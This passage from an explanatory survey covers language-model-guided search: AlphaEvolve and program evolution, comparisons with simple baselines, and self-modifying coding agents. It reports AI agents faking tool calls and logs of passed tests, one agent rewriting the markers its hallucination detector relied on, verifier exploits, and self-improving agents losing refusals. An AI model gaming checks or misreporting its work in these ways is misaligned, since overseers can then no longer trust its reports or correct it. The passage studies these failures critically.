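Random search did badly because more than half of its trials ran out of memory. Qwen3.5-27B almost never ran out of memory when it chose the 14 settings, but it kept trying similar values and hardly improved on the starting point. The same model did much better when it could edit the code.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models alone do not beat the classical methods, even when the models can edit the code. Claude Opus 4.6 differs from TPE by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between runs, so the two are tied. Centaur using the same model leads TPE by 0.0029, but with three runs each, that lead is only about twice its standard error. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which could change the ranking.

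It is also unclear how much the language model's suggestions contribute to Centaur. In one run, the model made 32% of the proposals but produced only 25% of the improvements to the best score. Some of its changes used knowledge that CMA-ES lacks. For example, it rounded a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. When the 27-billion-weight model controlled 80% of the trials, the average best score worsened to 0.9902.

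The comparison covers one task and ranks the methods by the results of five-minute training runs. It therefore shows which methods find good settings for short runs, but not whether those settings would also be best for a longer run or a larger model.

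## Evolving programs with language models

A language model that edits code can change an algorithm's structure as well as its settings. Program evolution puts such edits inside an evolutionary loop. The method has found new mathematical constructions that anyone can verify, and Google runs evolved programs in its data centres. It is less clear how much the evolutionary loop contributes, because much simpler searches did about as well in several comparisons from 2026.

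### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind presented FunSearch in 2023. One of its results concerned cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). FunSearch searched for a function that picks the points, rather than for the points themselves, because a few lines of code can describe a large, regular set. It also found rules for packing items into as few containers as possible.

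Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present its successor and compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code under evolution | one function, up to 10–20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time per evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on parallel accelerators |
| Language-model samples | millions | thousands |
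| Effect of a larger language model | none | better results |
| Scores | one | several at once |

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The starting program can be very crude. In the paper's illustration, the program trains a network to classify images, and one cycle goes as follows:

1. The database supplies a parent and a few other programs as inspiration. Here the parent's network classifies 86.2% of images correctly, and an earlier program's network 79.6%.
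2. AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement. In the illustration, it doubles the number of blocks in the network from three to six and switches to a different optimizer.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, which here means training the new network. It can use an evaluation cascade that starts with easy tests. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as the simplicity of the code.
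5. The child and its scores go into the database, from which later cycles draw their parents.

AlphaEvolve uses two language models, a fast one that produces many edits and a stronger one that occasionally contributes a better idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve's database keeps only correct, high-ranking programs. The database preserves variety by using MAP-Elites or "islands", which are separate populations that occasionally exchange candidates.

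The user also decides whether the evolved program constructs a solution directly or searches for one within a fixed computing budget. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits highly symmetric solutions, which have short descriptions, and that evolved search algorithms suit irregular ones.

### Mathematical results that anyone can check

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. You can treat a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve evolved a gradient-based search procedure, which then found the 48-multiplication method. Checking the result only requires expanding the 48 products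 and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication.

Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" in 56 years. The qualification matters, because another method with 48 multiplications is older than Strassen's. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd used the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each of the two subtracted products depends on only one row or one column, so a program can compute it once and reuse it. For 4 × 4 matrices, the 16 entries of the result need two new multiplications each, the four rows need eight in total, and the four columns need another eight, which makes 48. But the identity assumes that x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂. This is true of numbers but not of matrices, so Winograd's method does not work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix.

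AlphaEvolve's method has no such restriction. For 4,096 × 4,096 complex matrices, using it at all six levels of recursion takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. This reduction doesn't carry over to real matrices, because the method's intermediate products are complex and each requires at least three real multiplications.

The white paper also covers more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Some improvements are tiny, such as lowering the bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős about overlapping sets from 0.380927 to 0.380924. In another problem, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

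In the study of 67 problems, which also documented AlphaEvolve exploiting leaky verifiers, the system again matched the known results in most cases and improved on several. Gideoni and colleagues point out that, in that study, whether the search improved a bound or got stuck could depend on a person formulating the problem well or hinting at a relevant theorem.

Reports differ on how much work such a formulation takes. Google DeepMind said in its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that most of the mathematical experiments took hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A researcher working on a well-known open problem already has a precise score, which may explain part of the difference.

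### Google's own figures

The engineering results are harder to check because they concern Google's internal systems or its customers' software. All the figures below are the company's own, taken from the 2025 announcement and *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's account of the system's first year of use.

| Application | Reported gain | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | recovers 0.7% of worldwide computing resources | 2025 |
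| A matrix-multiplication kernel for Gemini | 23% faster, 1% less training time | 2025 |
| FlashAttention, a kernel for language models | up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | 2026 |
| A model for planning electricity grids | finds feasible solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | 2026 |
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less excess writing to storage | 2026 |
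| Training one of Klarna's largest models | twice as fast | 2026 |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | 2026 |

The scheduling figure is probably the strongest of these. By the time of the announcement, Google had used the evolved rule for over a year, so evidence of its performance no longer depended on the tests that guided the search. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, and Google says the new circuit had to pass correctness checks before engineers adopted it.

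Large percentage improvements can apply to small parts of a system. A kernel that runs 23% faster but shortens training by only 1% accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. FM Logistic's saving of just over 15,000 kilometres a year suggests that the evolved routes cover only about 144,000 kilometres a year, if the 10.4% refers to distance.

The 2026 account is explicitly a collection of the most significant results. It does not report how many projects failed, what the searches cost, or how well a simpler search would have performed with the same language model and evaluator. The gains may be real, but they do not show that AlphaEvolve's design caused them.

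### Simple baselines

Gideoni and colleagues directly tested how much the design contributes, using nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Since AlphaEvolve is not public, they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI. ShinkaEvolve divides its population into islands, rejects candidates that resemble earlier ones, and learns which of several language models to call. It has dozens of adjustable settings.

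The researchers compared it with two baselines, best-of-N applied to whole programs and sequential sampling. Sequential sampling worked in generations of 20 programs. For each new program, the language model saw three programs chosen at random from those in the previous generation that had run without errors. After ten generations, the search restarted from scratch. New programs in sequential sampling therefore build on earlier ones, but scores do not influence which programs become parents.

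Each method could spend $20 per problem on calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which paid for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve. These are the results for five of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published figures for comparison:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Best-of-N | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
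| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Gideoni and colleagues report that sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three, while best-of-N won on two, tied on two and lost on five. This supports the claim that sequential sampling performs about as well as ShinkaEvolve, but not the claim that best-of-N does. The evidence is limited because the experiment was expensive, so they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. One of the researchers works at Sakana AI and another did part of the work as an intern there, so bias against the company's system is unlikely.

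Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor for each of ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a program-evolution system designed for such competitions, in six of them, while best-of-N beat it in only two. Language models rarely wrote a working program on the first attempt in these competitions, so the researchers had to let both baselines debug their programs.

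Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten ALE-Bench programming problems when each method generated 50 programs. The researchers suggest that a strictly sequential search may follow a poor early idea for too long, which would matter more with only 50 programs. They scored the programs on the public test cases, though, so the ranking might change on the private ones.

### The problem statement and the prompt

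Reformulating a problem can matter more than changing the search method. The uncertainty inequality in the table concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. Under certain conditions, the product of A(f) and the same distance for the Fourier transform is at least some constant C. Every function that meets these conditions gives an upper bound on C, and the task is to find the lowest one.

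AlphaEvolve used an earlier formulation that builds f from four special polynomials, so the search only had to choose how much of each to include. This lowered the limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method in the comparison reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the limit about 20 times as much as the original search had.

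The researchers also restricted some problems to test whether the search space limits the best result a method can find. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods found the same packing, with radii totaling 2.514. Once every method finds the best result the search space allows, a better search algorithm can't improve on it. The problem formulation therefore has the largest effect, and in these systems people choose it outside the evolutionary loop.

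Prompts can also distort comparisons. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the middle. The system found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Three runs each are too few to be sure the difference is real. However, both baselines did worse with the expert prompt than with the plain one, perhaps because the advice addressed ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. A system's own prompt may therefore make its search method look better than it is.

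### What the edits change

The EvoTrace dataset also shows what program-evolution systems do during a run. Each run had 100 iterations, and the runs covered six mathematical problems as well as the ten problems from ALE-Bench. Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits into nine types, and its labels agreed well overall with those of human reviewers.

The most common type of edit was hyperparameter tuning, which changes numbers such as a step size or a limit on repetitions. Three rarer types were more likely to improve the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for structural changes to the algorithm, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits, and 3.58 times as high for edits that added an outside software library. If ordinary edits help 20% of the time, odds 3.58 times as high correspond to a 47% chance of improvement. The library figure is the least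 certain because it rests on only 104 edits and on the one label where the language model and the human reviewers did not agree well.

Only a few of the 100 iterations produced edits that the best program inherited. Its lineage typically had six steps on mathematical problems and four on programming problems.

The systems also kept restoring code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines the same lineage had removed, usually about five iterations earlier. The share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues interpret this as wasted effort, but restoring a line can be a sensible way to undo a bad edit. Part of the rise may also occur because a run accumulates more deleted lines for new ones to match.

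To test whether breakthroughs were repeatable, the researchers took 36 programs that had set a new best score and sent the original prompts to a language model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and they typically reached 76% of its score. The paper concludes that such gains are broadly reproducible, but the 76% figure doesn't establish this, because a breakthrough may score only slightly higher than its parent. If the parent already had 95% of the new score, a program with 76% would score lower than the parent.

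The tuning experiment gives clearer evidence. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and used Bayesian optimisation, a conventional method, to adjust the numbers in each program without changing its structure. With only 24 evaluations, this improved 22 of the 36. They compared 15 tuned programs with the best score of the whole evolutionary run, and 13 matched or beat it. On one problem about triangles, evolution had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning an intermediate program raised this to 0.886.

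On mathematical problems, it may therefore be more efficient to stop the evolution once it has found a promising structure and then tune the numbers with an ordinary optimiser. The tuning still needs a suitable starting program, and these programs came from the evolutionary runs.

### A genetic algorithm as a competitor

Another way to isolate the language model's contribution is to replace it with random mutation. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, made this comparison while searching for quantum error-correcting codes. Such a code spreads k logical qubits, which hold the data, over n physical qubits. Its distance d is the smallest number of physical qubits on which errors can corrupt the data without detection. A good code has a high value of

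k·d²/n.

The "gross code", a well-known earlier design, has n = 144, k = 12 and d = 12, so its value is 12.

The IBM researchers evolved programs that generate codes of several sizes. Over five search campaigns, the system examined about 200,000 codes and found 465 distinct ones. The language models cost about $400. Among the new codes that cannot be split into smaller ones, none beat the best earlier value for its size. One code that seemed to encode 24 qubits turned out to be two separate copies of the gross code.

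Cruz-Benito and colleagues compared the methods by adding up the highest k a method found for each of eight code sizes. They chose this measure because a computer can calculate k exactly.

| Method | Evaluations | Sum of the highest k |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm on the codes' exponents | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm on generator programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
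| Language model, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language model, third campaign | 49,699 | 704 |

The genetic algorithm on generator programs randomly changed the same kind of program that the language models edited, for example by altering a number or copying a block of code. It came close to the maximum possible sum of 1,080, but all its codes had a distance of at most 2, so they could not correct an error at an unknown position. The language models also found codes with distances of 6 or more. The best of these had a value of 8, or 12 if the two copies of the gross code count.

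This does not prove that language models are better at finding useful codes. The genetic algorithm received no information about distance, so it could not select against poor codes, and the language models had a larger budget. A fair test would give both methods the same scoring function and the same number of evaluations.

The language models' own score had also been misleading. In the first three campaigns, the evaluator estimated distances with a fast method that searches for harmful combinations of errors but can miss them, so it overestimated some distances by a factor of up to 12. One code with n = 360 and k = 40 had an estimated distance of 24 and an estimated value of 64, but its true distance was 2 and its true value 0.4. The worst overestimates occurred in codes with a high k, so the errors favoured poor candidates, which is the most harmful kind of error under strong selection.

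The error probably also influenced which edits looked successful. The largest gain in the first campaign, a 40% increase in score, came when a language model identified a structure in the code with the highest k and wrote a strategy to produce more codes with that structure. Exact calculations later showed that every code with this structure had a distance of 2 or 4. For the last two campaigns, the researchers therefore added exact distance calculations to the search loop for the most promising candidates.

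### When an elaborate search may be worthwhile

Elaborate systems may still have advantages over simple baselines in longer searches. AlphaEvolve's published results were better than those of all three $20 searches on five of the nine mathematical problems. The difference was large on the sphere problem in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, compared with 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so its design may not explain its lead. However, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve did worse without its evolutionary component in tests on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem.

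As in the search for a 20-bit string, inheritance helps most when a solution needs several improvements that rarely appear together and the score rises with each one. But if the language model writes a complete solution once in 500 attempts, best-of-N with 2,000 attempts has a 98% chance of finding one, and inheritance adds little.

The evidence fits this pattern. Google DeepMind describes an example from its work on matrix multiplication in which the changes took 15 mutations. In the Kaggle competitions, where programs are long and easily broken, sequential sampling did much better than best-of-N. But sequential sampling ignores scores when picking parents, so its success shows the value of building on earlier programs rather than selecting the best ones.

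A larger population may also help. In the quantum-code study, the second campaign kept 100 programs, and the third kept 1,000 and used the same language models. The third campaign found everything the second did and many additional codes, but it also ran for twice as many iterations. Its last 275 iterations produced only one small improvement.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents another open-source system, reports better results than ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems under matched budgets. This comparison between elaborate systems shows that design choices can matter, but not whether sequential sampling would have done as well. Even with larger budgets, complex systems do not seem clearly better. Gideoni and colleagues cite *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026), in which a very simple program-evolution method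 was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

### Problems that suit the method

Formal proof search suits program evolution because a false proof has almost no chance of passing an exact check. But if a proof checker only accepts or rejects complete proofs, it gives selection little basis for favoring one failed proof over another. Constructions such as circle packings have an advantage because a computer can both check them exactly and measure how good they are.

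*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) argues that research on computer systems is also particularly suitable. A researcher can run a new method for scheduling jobs or balancing loads on a fixed set of tasks, in a simulator or a real system, and measure its performance. Google's scheduling rule is an example. This measurement is less reliable than a proof check, however. The AI CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups came from a flaw in this kind of test, and a scheduler that does well on past jobs may do badly on new ones. Systems researchers therefore need a reliable timer and new workloads for the final evaluation.

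Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, because a search with thousands of candidates needs automatic scores. Many other tasks have an automatic score that captures only part of what people want. The user faces this problem even when someone else provides the search. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the AlphaEvolve service supplies the language models, the program database and the prompts, but the customer is responsible for the evaluator.

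## Agents that modify themselves and are selected

In program evolution, the system that writes the edits usually stays the same while the programs improve. A self-modifying agent edits its own code, so each candidate also writes the edits that produce its children. If selection makes the agents better programmers, their later edits should improve too. Coding agents have made large gains on benchmarks this way. In several experiments, however, self-improving agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

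### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a language-model agent in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their candidates are coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The first agent could only run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration goes as follows:

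1. The program draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The evaluator tests the child on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

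An agent that solves a share α of the tasks and has n working children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen.

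In 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, the share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain is consistent with the optimizer's curse. The best agents could replace a single piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best one, a form of best-of-N that the search had found.

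The SWE-bench score also comes from tasks that guided the search, so the tests on other benchmarks and models are more informative. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the first agent. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini beat the first agent there by only slightly more than one percentage point with either of two Claude models. Its changes may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

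### Ablations and cost

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent wrote every edit, performance on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, so almost two-thirds of the gain did not require agents that modify themselves. When agents did modify themselves, 51% of the resulting agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent wrote every edit.

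The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it always modified the latest working agent regardless of its score, so it lacked selection as well as diversity. The version that always picked the best parent is a better test of whether weaker agents are worth keeping, and it scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench. The full system's best lineage on that benchmark included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

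A full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The runs without self-modification or without the archive had the same number of iterations but cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison does not control for spending. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not just luck. For SWE-bench, the researchers report one result per version.

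The system could improve only the code around its language model, not the model itself, the benchmark, or the rules for the archive and the choice of parents. *HyperAgents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later extended the approach beyond coding and made the procedure for self-modification editable too.

### The agent that disabled the detector

The language model in these agents sometimes pretended to use a tool. It wrote a log showing that all of a program's tests had passed when it hadn't run them. The agent later read this log and treated the tests as passed, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which took part in the research.

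The researchers ran the system for 150 iterations to fix the problem. They scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding faked tool calls, and up to 2 if it also used real tools throughout. To detect fakes, they had the agent's code add special markers to the record of every real tool call. A model imitating such a record would copy the markers into its own text, which the detection code searched for them. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the detection code from them.

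Agent 96 in the archive scored 1.67 points with a genuine partial solution. Agents in its lineage had improved the logging of tool calls and tried measures such as deleting faked calls from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had replaced the markers with a different record format. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found nothing, even though the model could still fake tool calls.

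The change looks like ordinary tidying, and a code comment describes it as a switch to a structured format, so it is unclear whether the language model was trying to defeat the detector. Selection would favour the change either way, and a rule that picked the highest-scoring agent would have returned agent 114. The researchers noticed the exploit because the archive records every change to the code. They also report that such exploits were more common when the agents could see the detection code, so hiding that code reduced the exploits but did not prevent them.

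### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that solves many tasks is not necessarily good at producing better agents. Its high score may be luck, or it may solve tasks with code that is hard to extend. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared the measures that guide self-improving systems with how well each agent's lineage later performed. For two earlier methods, which rely on an agent's own performance, the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, so these measures explain at most about a fifth of the variance in lineage performance.

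Wang and colleagues therefore score an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants:

clade score = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade

Suppose agent A passes 8 of 10 tests, but its two children pass 3 and 4. Agent B passes 5, and its children pass 7 and 9. A's clade score is 15/30, or 50%, and B's is 21/30, or 70%, so the search is more likely to build on B. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk production. The clade score correlated with later success on the two benchmarks at 0.63 and 0.78.

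The program uses Thompson sampling to choose the next parent. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution based on its clade's passed and failed tests, then picks the agent with the highest number. A clade with few tests has a wide distribution, so its agent is sometimes picked even if the clade's results so far are mediocre. The program also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on agents that keep failing.

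At the end, the method returns the agent with the highest pessimistic estimate instead of the highest raw score. If the estimate is the 5th percentile, an agent that passed 3 of 3 tests gets 0.47, while one that passed 40 of 50 gets about 0.69. This protects against picking an agent that was just lucky on a few tests.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent reached 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the two earlier methods, and it used less than half the computing time. These percentages would fit a test of 60 tasks, so the lead over the better competitor would be only two tasks. The agent also worked with a larger model on a related benchmark, where it matched the best officially checked agent designed by people, which is a stronger result.

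Wang and colleagues prove that knowing exactly how good each clade's best agent will become would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The clade score is a rough substitute because it averages over descendants, so one breakthrough among many failures can go unnoticed. The program reduces this problem by testing strong agents more often. A new agent has no test results, so *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) proposes predicting its value from its parent and the code change before running it.

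### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

All these searches rely on a fixed benchmark, which many tasks lack. Datasets of reviewed papers and graded proofs exist, for example, but no automatic test can score a new paper or proof. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) evolves the evaluators together with the agents they judge. The name refers to the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

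The search divides its budget into periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents that write papers, proofs or code.
2. Meanwhile, the search also produces new evaluators and scores them on a fixed set of known answers, such as human grades. The researchers call this set the anchor.
3. When the epoch ends, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better on the anchor than the current one, again by a pessimistic estimate.
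4. The program deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It then rescores old agents when it needs them.

The last step matters because 80% from a lenient reviewer may be worth less than 40% from a strict one. The comparison below is with a Huxley-style search with fixed evaluators.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Co-evolved evaluator | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, difficult coding tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | held-out tests |
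| Polyglot | 69.9% | 71.7% | held-out tests |
| Papers accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% | four AI reviewers |
| Olympiad proofs, 0 to 7 points | 3.73 | 4.33 | three AI graders |

In the coding experiments, an evolved code reviewer provided a second score alongside the results of the benchmark's own tests. The DeepSWE percentages correspond to 21 and 23 of 28 tasks. If the held-out set had only 28 tasks, the two-task lead could easily be due to chance.

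The best paper writer and prover also came from searches that used four to five times as many tokens as the baseline. When the searches used about as many tokens as the baseline, the co-evolved writer still reached 38.8%, but the prover did no better than the baseline. The higher acceptance rate is hard to interpret because one reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers, another accepted 86%, and no human reviewed them.

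### Cycling, lost contrast and joint drift

In co-evolution, both sides can keep changing without either getting better. One way this happens is cycling, where each new version beats its current opponent but loses to an older one, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose reviewers start rejecting long papers, so writers shorten them. Reviewers then reject papers that lack detail, and writers make them long again. Testing each side against old opponents would reveal the cycle. The Red Queen system does something similar in its experiments on papers and DeepSWE. It keeps outputs that the previous evaluator accepted and rewards new evaluators for rejecting them. The fixed anchor also makes it harder for evaluators to cycle.

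Selection also stops working if one side becomes much stronger than the other. An evaluator that accepts everything or nothing gives all candidates the same score, so selection has no effect. If it accepts each of a set of similar papers independently with probability p, two papers get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is 50% when the evaluator accepts half of the papers and about 2% when it accepts one in 100, as one of the four reviewers did with the baseline's papers.

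The most serious danger is joint drift, in which the agents and evaluators converge on something the designers did not want. Both then score higher while the intended quality stays the same or falls. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a version of this problem in which a system's revised version scored better on tests the system had written but worse in a protected evaluation.

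The proof experiment contains a possible sign of joint drift. Removing the co-evolved grader from the panel lowered the co-evolved prover's average score from 4.33 to 4.03, close to the human-designed prover's 4.08. This implies that the co-evolved grader gave the prover it evolved with about 4.9 points on average and the human-designed prover about 4.1. The averages are uncertain by about 0.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. But the co-evolved prover also earned full marks less often than the human-designed one, at 48% compared with 55%.

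Iacob and colleagues did correct one such bias, a reviewer's preference for AI-written papers. A reviewer evolved without co-evolution accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. When they rewarded reviewers for rejecting papers that their predecessor had accepted, the resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both kinds. But it was less accurate on the human-written papers, half of which should have been accepted. The reward applied to every AI-written paper in the set, so it would penalize a reviewer for accepting a good one.

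The anchor limits joint drift only for the kinds of work it contains. If writers learn to produce papers unlike any in the anchor, an evaluator can do well on the anchor and still misjudge the new papers, which would be an extremal Goodhart failure.

### Safety behaviour lost during self-improvement

A benchmark of coding tasks gives no points for refusing to write malicious software. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents keep such behaviour while they improve at other things. They looked at changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, meaning the sequence of steps in which it calls the model. For memory and workflow, they asked coding agents to write harmful programs before and after self-improvement:

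| What changed | Refused before | Refused after | Refused after a simple countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, three rounds on SWE-bench | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow, 20 search iterations | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The agent's memory contained strategies it had distilled from earlier programming tasks, and the model's weights did not change. The countermeasures were instructions to treat memories only as references and to consider safety when combining answers.

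Only the workflow experiment searched among candidates and kept the one with the best score. The winning workflow asked the model for three independent solutions and then combined or chose among them. This last step tended to select detailed programs, and working malware is more detailed than a refusal. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time, three independent attempts all end in refusal only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Refusals of the same request are not independent, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how selecting among answers can remove most refusals without changing the model.

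Memory can also cause an agent's behaviour to change suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

Agents created or used tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases on average, but this result is harder to interpret because there was no measurement from before self-improvement. Models that retrained themselves on their own data also became less safe. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

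Later work found similar losses:

- *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. Adding examples of refusals helped, but agents then also refused acceptable requests.
- *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed three models through 500 steps of self-training with two algorithms. They refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start and 70–75% at the end, with most of the loss in the first 200 steps.
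- *SEABench* (2026) counted 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by self-improving agents and 833 in as many attempts by unchanged ones, or 32% compared with 24%. The tests came from a procedure that looked for failures, so they do not show how common failures are in ordinary use.

Safeguards can disappear by chance even if removing them brings no advantage, much as weights drift in directions that the score does not measure. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines how an agent can lose redundant safeguards through the step that accepts or rejects its edits. If the language model would refuse a request anyway, deleting a written rule against it changes no test result, including the result of a safety test. The loss shows only when the model's own refusal fails, for example after the model is replaced. If each accepted edit has a 2% chance of deleting such a rule, the rule has a 20% chance of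 surviving 80 accepted edits.

One acceptance rule in *Masked Erosion* resets the child's safety instructions to the parent's version before the child is evaluated. This protects the text, but it would not have prevented the loss in the workflow experiment, which came from the way the agent combined its answers. Developers therefore also have to test behaviour, and testing only the final agent is not enough. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a correct final program does not prove that the earlier generations ran safely. Each earlier agent executed code and could have caused damage that left no trace in the final version.

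## What selection on behaviour leaves open about a system's goals

A coding benchmark does not measure an agent's refusals or its goals. Systems with different goals can behave alike throughout selection and behave differently only later, when their situation changes.

### The underdetermination argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Selection acts only on behaviour in the selection environment.
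2. Several different goals can produce the same behaviour there.
3. Those goals produce different behaviour in other environments.

If all three are true, a high score does not determine which goal a system has or what it will do elsewhere.

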